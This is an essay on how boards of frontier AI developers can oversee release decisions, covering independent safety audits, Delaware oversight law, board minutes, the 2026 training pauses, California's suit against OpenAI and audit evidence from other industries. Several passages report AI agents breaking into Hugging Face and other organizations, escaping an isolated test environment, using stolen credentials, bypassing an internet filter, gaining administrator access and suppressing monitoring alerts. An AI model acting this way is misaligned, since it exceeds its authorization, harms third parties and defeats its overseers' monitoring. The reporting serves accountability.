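The board has a firm role in one part of the policy. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the company's risk reports. But if a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Williams and Freund would go further and require the board to sign off on any model above a certain level of capability. That rule would be easier to apply because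 nobody would have to decide whether the comparison had been "major". Other boards could adopt either rule without giving up any freedom to release.

### What investors and the law allow

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, TechCentral.ie reports. It also told them that it would lose to rivals if its AI did not become able to improve itself. The company did not promise to slow down alone. As Mowshowitz reads its position, it will accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry.

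This matches what Anthropic has said elsewhere. In July 2026 it endorsed a petition by employees of frontier developers that asked for tools to pace AI development deliberately (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), though having such tools is different from deciding to use them.

The prospectus also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If that happens, the same three-week audit would take up a growing share of each model's time on the market. Developers would then face the most pressure to shorten audits just as their models became more dangerous.

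Directors have more legal room to accept delay than these warnings might suggest. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a decision on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. Judges do not normally ask whether the decision was right. Shareholders who sued over a delayed launch would usually have to show that the directors had a personal stake in it, acted in bad faith or failed to inform themselves. An auditor's report is good evidence that they informed themselves.

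In an ordinary company such as Meta, Alphabet or Nvidia, the directors' reasons must still relate to shareholders' long-term interests. That is rarely difficult, because a dangerous product can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. In the worked example, such a board would start from the $10 billion the company itself would lose. It could count the $40 billion that strangers would lose only to the extent that those losses would eventually hurt the company.

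Directors of a public benefit corporation can count the strangers' losses directly. At Anthropic, directors have to weigh shareholders' returns against the purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". If they gave all $50 billion full weight, the lone audit that looked like a loss of $250 million would become a gain of $70 million. The law doesn't require any particular weight.

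Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that some sensible person would approve. That covers directors who delay a release, but it gives nearly the same protection to directors who read and consider an auditor's warning, then release the model anyway. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance, and they are the people most likely to complain about a delay.

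OpenAI is a special case because of the conditions on which Delaware's attorney general accepted its restructuring in October 2025. One is that directors of the commercial company may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. Taken literally, that would remove m from the formula whenever they judged whether a model was safe enough to release. They could still count harm to the mission against a delay, and a board that accepted Anthropic's argument about careless rivals might conclude that a delay would cause such harm.

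### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first long halt followed the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

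Later that month, on 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then began a wider pause, covering other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

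On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

Anthropic's halts were narrower. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practice tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests.

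| What stopped | How long | Trigger | What rivals did | Who is known to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Meta, xAI and DeepSeek released models in August | OpenAI; board or management not known |
| OpenAI: most work on its top models that involved tools | No end date announced | The agent that got past the filter, or the earlier probing of government sites | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September | OpenAI; board or management not known |
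| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | Its own internal tests | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the report | OpenAI; board or management not known |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Apparently its models' break-ins | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | Anthropic; board or management not known |

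No rival is known to have paused in response to any of these halts. The releases in the table do not prove that rivals took advantage of them, because companies plan launches well ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in the summer, but each was responding to its own incident, and neither halt appears to have been part of an agreement. Both companies seem to have announced their pauses only after starting them, which gave competitors little chance to join in.

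On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security. Companies can evidently accept a delay they choose themselves and still oppose one that binds the whole industry.

Any commercial harm from the summer pauses is hard to detect. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes its troubles to models that users disliked, data retention problems and the strength of GPT-6 Astra, and mentions a possible seasonal dip. OpenAI also paused for two weeks, yet it gained on Anthropic in the same quarter. Anthropic's pause did not stop it from releasing new models on 1 and 22 September. This is some evidence that a leading developer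 can pause for a few weeks without losing its position. It is weak evidence about longer pauses, and the effects of lost training time may appear only in later models.

It is also unclear who made the decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has explicit power over releases, so it could have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra, but management could also have shelved the model on its own. Management seems more likely to have ordered the training pauses, because the committee's power over training is less explicit. Outsiders played a part in the first case. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, but METR's investigation of the incident appeared only after the pause had begun.

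Every known trigger was either an incident or an internal test. These cases show that companies will act once something has gone wrong or their own staff have found a fault. They provide no direct evidence about *a*, the chance in the formula that a board will hold back a profitable model because an outside auditor advises it to. In the worked example, the audit lost money whenever that chance was below 66%.

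## How are these decisions recorded, and who can read the record?

A board normally records a release decision in its minutes, which the public can't read. Shareholders can sometimes obtain them, and regulators and opponents in a lawsuit can obtain much more. In two Delaware cases, one over contaminated ice cream and the other over two plane crashes, shareholders sued directors based largely on what was missing from the minutes.

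### Delaware's oversight duty

The business judgment rule protects decisions that directors actually made, such as accepting a delay. The oversight duty covers harm directors failed to prevent because they never looked into it.

The modern rule comes from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Prosecutors had accused Caremark, a health care company, of paying doctors to refer patients to it. Caremark paid about $250 million in fines and settlements, and shareholders sued on its behalf to recover the money from the directors, who seem to have been partly unaware of the payments to doctors.

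In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up a system of "espionage" to catch wrongdoing. William Allen, who later headed the state's Court of Chancery, thought directors still needed a reporting system. In his view, they must try in good faith to make sure accurate information reaches them in time to act on it. He left the level of detail to the directors and accepted that no system would catch everything.

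Caremark's board had a committee for audit and ethics, and lawyers regularly updated the company's rules on contracts with doctors. In February 1993 the outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported no material weakness in the company's controls. A grand jury indicted Caremark 18 months later, but Allen saw a "very low probability" that the directors had breached their duty. He approved a settlement in which the company promised tighter procedures and the directors paid nothing.

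The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors break the rule if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they have one and consciously ignore it.

### Blue Bell's minutes

Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. According to the complaint in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the company had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten more in 2014. Managers knew about the problem, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings contain no discussion of listeria. In September 2014 a manager told the directors that a recent outside audit of sanitation "went well". That was the only mention of food safety at board level until February 2015, when Blue Bell began recalling products over an outbreak that killed three people.

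The lower court dismissed the case. Blue Bell had safety manuals, government inspections and outside audits, and its managers regularly reported to the board on operations, so the judge thought the shareholder was really complaining that the system had worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed because all of this was part of management's work and didn't show that the board itself oversaw food safety. It inferred from the minutes that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

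The sanitation audit did not help the directors, who had heard only a two-word assessment of it. A safety committee that learns only that an AI audit "went well" would be in a similar position. But Strine lists a board's own use of outside auditors among the facts that usually defeat claims like the one those directors faced. Directors are therefore better protected if they commission the audit and read the report than if managers do both.

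### Boeing's committees

Boeing had much more elaborate paperwork, according to the complaint and company documents described in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). Its board had five standing committees and reviewed the company's main risks every year, but no committee's charter mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee handled general risk, focusing on finance and production. An internal Safety Review Board handled employees' safety concerns but had no link to the directors.

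In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed its nose down. The board's response left few records:

- The chief executive first wrote to the directors about the crash a week later and told them that the aircraft was safe.
- The board held its first call about it on 23 November. Attendance was optional, and there are no minutes.
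- In December the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters.
- In February 2019 the directors recorded a decision to delay any investigation, normally until the regulators had finished theirs.

Less than a month after that decision, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The board did not set up a committee to examine airplane safety until April.

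The missing records also undermined the directors' public account. David Calhoun, then the lead director, told newspapers that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft. No minutes or agendas from November 2018 to March 2019 mention a discussion of grounding, and Zurn treated his statements as false.

### What the missing records proved

Both courts let the lawsuits continue without deciding whether the directors had broken the law. Judges at this stage assume that a complaint's specific allegations are true and ask whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. The gaps in the minutes were enough to meet that test, which gave shareholders the right to demand more documents and question witnesses.

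The law firm Weil (2021) points directors to the statement in the Boeing ruling that it is reasonable to infer that helpful evidence missing from the company's documents "does not exist". A director who remembers a long discussion of safety may therefore get no credit for it at this stage if nobody wrote it down.

Boeing's directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. Their insurers paid, so the case hurt the directors' reputations more than their finances.

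Such cases remain unusual. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and later judges have often repeated the phrase. Shareholders must show that directors knew they were failing in their duty, which is much harder than showing carelessness. Courts dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors, although people had died, because GM had a system for reporting risks to the board and the shareholders merely wanted a better one. In *Stone v. Ritter*, a bank paid $50 million over failures to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, but its directors won, partly because an outside auditor's report showed that they had received regular updates.

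### Would the duty reach an AI developer?

Most of the large developers are Delaware companies. A complaint by the Florida Attorney General's Office lists the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company, as Delaware corporations. SpaceX, xAI's parent, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware cases wouldn't bind a court judging its directors.

The courts were strict with Blue Bell and Boeing because safety was "mission critical" to both. Safety is arguably just as central to OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI. The duty can also apply to a company with several businesses. Boeing had four business segments, and commercial airplanes brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017. But Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could more easily argue that frontier model safety is one risk among many.

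The duty also applies most clearly to breaches of law. Food and aircraft companies work under detailed safety rules. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that turned out badly, such as Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. New state AI laws bring AI developers closer to the position of food and aircraft companies. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that ignored its own framework could be breaking the law.

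A regulator's approval would not be enough to show that the board itself had monitored safety. Boeing's directors pointed to the government's certification of the 737 MAX, as Blue Bell's had pointed to inspections, but neither court accepted this as proof. If the UK AI Security Institute tested a model and only the developer's managers saw the results, the directors could not rely on the test as proof either.

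OpenAI and Anthropic already have board-level safety committees, so a claim that they had no reporting system would probably fail. Shareholders would instead need to show that directors received a serious warning and deliberately did nothing. An auditor's report could be that warning, so commissioning an audit makes it difficult for directors to plead ignorance of its findings, although it also helps them show that they have a reporting system.

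Even a successful claim would mainly compensate the company for its losses. People harmed by its model would have to bring their own lawsuits.

### Who can obtain the records

Shareholders can inspect a company's books and records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The Blue Bell shareholder obtained the board's minutes this way before he sued. Courts could also order a company to produce emails if its formal records were inadequate.

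Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally obtain only records on a fixed list, which includes board and committee minutes, papers given to directors in connection with their decisions, and basic documents such as the charter and recent accounts. They must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity". To get records outside the list, they must also show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential.

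The list should include an auditor's report that the safety committee considered before voting on a release, but normally not a report that only managers received. It is less clear whether the list covers a report that the committee received "for information" without making a decision. Much of the evidence about Boeing's directors came from emails, which shareholders would now find harder to get before suing. But if a company has no minutes, a court can order it to give shareholders their functional equivalent, which may include the board's emails.

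Anyone who buys a share in Anthropic can now request the company's records, but the request may not cover the Long-Term Benefit Trust's own notes because the trust is separate from the company. OpenAI's shareholders may not be able to get the safety committee's minutes from the commercial company, because the committee belongs to the Foundation, a nonprofit without shareholders.

State attorneys general supervise nonprofits and can demand documents from companies they are investigating. California's attorney general subpoenaed documents from OpenAI in October 2026. California's SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the public can't obtain those reports through an ordinary records request. The European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents.

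**Opponents in a lawsuit** can usually demand relevant emails, drafts and messages from each other, and question directors under oath, once the case survives an attempt to dismiss it. Section 220's limits do not apply to this process, known as discovery.

The public depends on what a company publishes, what employees leak and what ends up in court files. It knows about Boeing's optional board call, for example, because shareholders sued.

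### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC but no individual directors, and it doesn't rely on the oversight duty. It could still bring internal safety records into court.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed testing environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He claims that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair and deceptive business practices and that its conduct amounted to a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues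 OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that its agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the changes and the lost profits would probably matter more to OpenAI.

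OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. The company had earlier described the attack as a "warning shot".

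OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, used stolen credentials and exploited an unknown software flaw. The figure of more than 80 incidents comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general, and IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In mid-November the case was still at the stage of allegations, and Bonta had not proved that OpenAI knew its testing environment was unsafe, misled anyone or broke the law.

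The dispute over what was foreseeable could depend on what OpenAI's staff wrote before July. Notes showing that they tested the environment's isolation and why they trusted it would help the company, while written warnings to managers that nobody acted on would help the state. If staff wrote nothing, OpenAI would struggle to show that anyone had considered the danger. For the directors, it would matter whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier incidents and how it responded.

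### Reasons to write less

A company's lawyers may advise it to keep safety records short for three good reasons, but none of these justifies leaving out why the board made its decision.

**Liability.** Five days after the second Boeing crash, a director named Arthur Collins proposed a full board meeting on quality. He later recalled that board meetings at Medtronic, a medical device company, had begun with product quality and safety. His advice was good, but Zurn treated his emails as evidence that the directors had known what a proper system looked like. Bonta similarly quotes OpenAI's publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

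Collins' emails were damaging mainly because the board had done so little before he wrote them. If he had sent them in 2011, when the board approved the 737 MAX, and the board had followed his advice, the directors could have used them in their defense. Under the business judgment rule, Allen wrote, directors are not liable even for a decision a judge considers "stupid" if they used a rational process or acted in good faith. They need a record to show that process. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, a 2021 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, therefore stresses that boards should document their oversight in a form they can produce under section 220.

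This reply is weaker when victims sue the company. A jury may care less about the board's process than about a memo that puts the cost of waiting at $100 million a week. Leaving out the figure wouldn't solve the problem, because managers would probably have mentioned it in emails. A board can at least make sure its record also covers the harm it considered and the steps it took to reduce that harm.

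**Legal privilege.** American companies can usually withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice, as well as documents they prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Some therefore hire outside investigators through a law firm to try to keep the report secret. A company could try the same with a safety audit.

Commissioning an audit through lawyers might not keep the report confidential. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report that the security firm Mandiant had written about a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. An AI developer that used an audit to decide on a release, or to satisfy Illinois's law, would struggle to argue that the report was mainly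 for its lawyers. Delaware courts can also order a company to show privileged documents to shareholders for good cause, as they did with Walmart in 2014.

Secrecy also defeats much of the purpose of an independent audit. A board can solve most of the problem by keeping the auditor's factual report, which the company should expect others to read one day, separate from the lawyers' confidential advice on its legal consequences. The auditor's contract should forbid lawyers from moving unwelcome findings from the report into the advice.

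Some audit findings could help attackers, but directors can usually decide what to do without knowing exactly how a tester got past the safeguards. The minutes can state how serious the fault is, how much skill an attacker would need and who has to repair it, while the method stays in an annex that only a few people can open. Similarly, SB 53 lets developers remove sensitive passages from published documents, but they must explain in general terms what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

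### What developers write down now

Developers already produce a lot of safety documents. Few of them record why the company decided to release a model when it did.

| Record | Who usually reads it | Does it give the reason for a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Board and committee minutes | Directors and company lawyers | They give the result. The reason appears only if the board includes it |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Management, the board and the trust, with a public version | Yes, as far as risk is concerned. They explain why the company considers the danger acceptable |
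| OpenAI's internal reports on capabilities and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group and management | They give the evidence behind the group's recommendation, not the final decision |
| System cards | The public | Mostly the result. They cover tests and safeguards, but rarely the options the company rejected or the cost of waiting |
| Reports of non-compliance | The board | No. They describe breaches of the company's own policy |
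| Employees' safety reports under SB 53 | Officers and directors, normally every quarter | No. They describe concerns and the company's response |

A system card might report that a model stayed below the company's threshold for biological risk, but readers wouldn't know whether an auditor had asked for more time. Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a full explanation, though management uses them to argue for its own conclusion.

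Reports of non-compliance can be just as important to directors, because they can reveal a problem that management has stopped noticing. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy required the Responsible Scaling Officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. At Boeing, employees' warnings never reached the directors. When warnings do reach them, a committee should record what it did about each serious case, because shareholders could argue that the board consciously ignored a warning if the minutes contain no response.

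None of these documents reliably records the options, the auditor's opinion and the commercial pressure together. That is one reason outsiders still can't tell whether boards or managers ordered the pauses of 2026.

### A specimen record

The half-page record below is fictional, but its cost of waiting, $100 million a week, comes from the earlier worked example. In this scenario, the auditor had asked for eight weeks to test a model's safeguards against biological misuse but had received only five by the planned release date.

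| Safety committee, 9 March 2027 | Release of Model X, planned for 10 March |
|---|---|
| Papers read | Auditor's interim report, with a restricted security annex; management's estimate of the cost of delay |
| Options | A: Release on 10 March and end the audit. B: Release on 10 March with the biology filter at its strictest setting while the auditor finishes. C: Wait until 31 March for the full audit |
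| Auditor's view, in its own words | "We had five of the eight weeks we requested. We found no serious help with biological weapons in the public version. We did not finish testing whether a patient attacker could defeat the filter over many sessions. We would prefer to finish before release." |
| Cost of waiting | $300 million for three weeks, according to management. The auditor did not check this figure. A rival released a similar model in February |
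| Decision | Option B, by three votes to one. The majority believes the strict filter makes the remaining risk acceptable for three weeks. It rejected option A because an important test is unfinished |
| Dissent | Ms. Okafor voted for option C. The company can recover lost sales but cannot take back a dangerous answer |
| Conditions | The head of safeguards reviews blocked biology requests every day. The auditor keeps full access until 31 March. If the auditor defeats the filter, the chief executive switches off biology answers within 24 hours, without another vote |
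| Review date | 6 April 2027, with the auditor present and the final report in the papers |

If an attacker defeated the filter on 20 March, the record would prove that the directors had known about the unfinished test. It would also show that they had read the auditor's warning, considered waiting and limited the danger, which is the kind of process Delaware judges look for. Victims suing the company might still persuade a jury that Ms. Okafor had been right.

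The committee's secretary should write the record before the release, when nobody knows how the decision will turn out, and let Ms. Okafor check the account of her dissent. The auditor should also approve the passage about its audit. Otherwise, a manager could replace four careful sentences with a statement that the audit went well.

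## Do audits work in other industries?

Audits in other industries are often misleading when a company picks and pays its own auditor. In the best experiment, changing how auditors were chosen and paid cut false reports by about 80%, and the worst polluters polluted less. Evidence from financial, factory and food audits is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that helped the experiment succeed, so the problem it identified applies to AI more directly than the solution it tested.

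### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an outside environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

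The system had strict formal rules. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify any who filed a false report, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

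Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The regulator approved the changes and took part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. About half the plants, chosen at random, moved to new terms:

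- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check, but the colleges arrived unannounced.
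- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors there. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' readings.

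| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for soot and dust that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings, for all pollutants, that falsely showed a plant within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The cluster of readings just under the limit suggests that auditors on the old terms were inventing numbers. They reported 93% of plants as within the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found 59% above it. An invented reading just below the limit probably attracts less attention than one far below it.

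Under the new terms, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, though some auditors still skewed their readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new terms gave them a reason to be honest, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

### Why the factories became cleaner

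Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group on the new terms (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants on the old terms inflated the overall difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

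The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the plants that had been polluting most. These plants probably cut their pollution because honest reports put them at much greater risk of severe penalties than other plants. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%.

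The new terms made auditors more truthful about all kinds of plants, but plants changed their behavior only when somebody was likely to act on the findings. This matters for a board because directors can easily confuse truthful audits with audits that change behavior.

Duflo and colleagues cannot determine how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new group received all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money without auditing more carefully. Repeat checks do little if factories still choose the auditor, since a reputation for leniency attracts clients. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the sampling.

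There is some evidence that the bonus for accuracy made auditors more honest. Reported pollution at plants on the new terms had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the bonus began for every plant in the group at the same time, so another change at the start of the year could have caused the jump.

The test also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, mostly from lower pollution, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

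### Enron and the audit committee rule

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could lose both contracts if it upset Enron's managers. Its auditors also sometimes had to judge work that its consultants had helped design.

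A retired Stanford accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee. A Senate inquiry found that the company's auditor, Andersen, had told the committee in 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk, and that no director had asked for a second opinion. The committee had both expertise and a warning, so Andersen was not solely to blame for Enron's failure.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made the audit committee of each listed company responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. The auditor reports directly to the committee. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company, and they can hire their own lawyers and advisers at its expense. The act also stops auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It requires checks on internal controls too, and companies have complained about the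 cost of these checks ever since.

This is the nearest existing model for a safety committee that hires its own auditor, but it goes less far than the Gujarat experiment because the company still pays the auditor, and the auditor still wants to keep the client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not include that requirement. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

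It is hard to tell how much the audit committee rule has improved accounts. Congress introduced it alongside several other reforms and applied it to nearly all listed companies, which left no similar group for comparison. Researchers can check whether companies with more independent committees have more reliable accounts, but a link would not show that independence caused the difference, because companies with honest managers may be more willing to appoint independent directors.

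### Inspecting the auditors

The effect of inspecting auditors is easier to measure. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects and can discipline audit firms. It began inspecting different auditors at different times, and the date the inspection regime first applied to a company also depended on when the company's financial year ended. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used these differences to compare companies already under the regime with companies not yet under it.

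One study found that investors responded more strongly to news about a company's earnings after public oversight of auditors began. Trading around annual reports also increased. Suppose two companies each announce profits 10% above expectations. If investors trust only the second company's accounts, its share price may jump while the first company's hardly moves. A stronger response suggests that investors trust the reported earnings more.

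The staggered start makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of the years before and after 2002. However, Gipper and colleagues measured investors' trust, which could rise without the accounts becoming more accurate. Customers might similarly trust an AI developer more after an audit that missed a serious fault.

Inspections have not made auditors thorough. The PCAOB has repeatedly criticized audits for inattention to detail and box-ticking, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also say that many people assume a clean financial audit rules out fraud, when auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of major errors.

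Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The audit firm EY had approved its accounts for years. Financial auditors have long experience and legal backing but still have a poor record of catching deliberate deception, so a safety committee should not expect a short AI audit to do better.

### Who inspects a factory, and who pays

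Many clothing, toy and electronics brands require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on working conditions and send auditors to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 of these audits by one large auditing firm at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors reported an average of about 6.5 violations per audit.

The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, could not explain the results. The number of violations still varied with the auditors and with the source of their fee:

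| Feature of the audit | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team had both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more training courses | About one more violation |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. Surprise visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

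All these results are correlations. Short and colleagues had no repeat checks like those in Gujarat, so they could tell that two kinds of team reported different numbers but not which team was right. They argue that chance played a large part in who visited which factory, because the auditing firm assigned people mainly by language and availability, but they cannot rule out some hidden difference between the audits.

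The 8% difference for audits that suppliers paid for is much smaller than the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat. The two figures are for different things, and labor conditions are harder to measure than pollutants. But the contrast is consistent with Duflo and colleagues' view that the parts of their package depended on one another. A board that only moves the auditor's fee into its own budget may not gain much.

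The result on returning auditors creates a dilemma for AI developers. A returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers or may keep looking in the same places, but a new one needs time to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes a long time to learn a client's books, as it surely does at a frontier AI developer. An embedded assessor knows the company well but is also the most exposed to the risks of familiarity. One way to manage this is to keep the same audit firm but rotate its staff. California's greenhouse gas rules go further and require companies to switch to a different emissions verification firm every six years.

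Short and colleagues also interviewed managers at companies that hire these auditors. The managers chose the firm very carefully but mostly let it decide whom to send. A safety committee could easily do the same after a long search for a reputable auditor. It would do better to ask for the names and training of the people who will do the work.

Finding violations is useful only if factories fix them. On average, a factory's fourth audit reported 2.8 fewer violations than its first. Conditions may have improved, or managers may have learned what auditors look for. In a second study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when they faced a greater risk of exposure and when their auditors were highly trained, especially if the monitoring program took a cooperative approach. These are correlations too, but the result on exposure fits what happened in Gujarat, where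 the plants with the most to fear from an honest report cleaned up the most.

### Three faults that auditors missed

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. The standard clearly prohibited both hazards, so the failure was in the inspection. Managers may have unlocked the exits for the auditors' visit, but barred windows are hard to hide. A second team arriving unannounced, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, would have had a good chance of seeing them.

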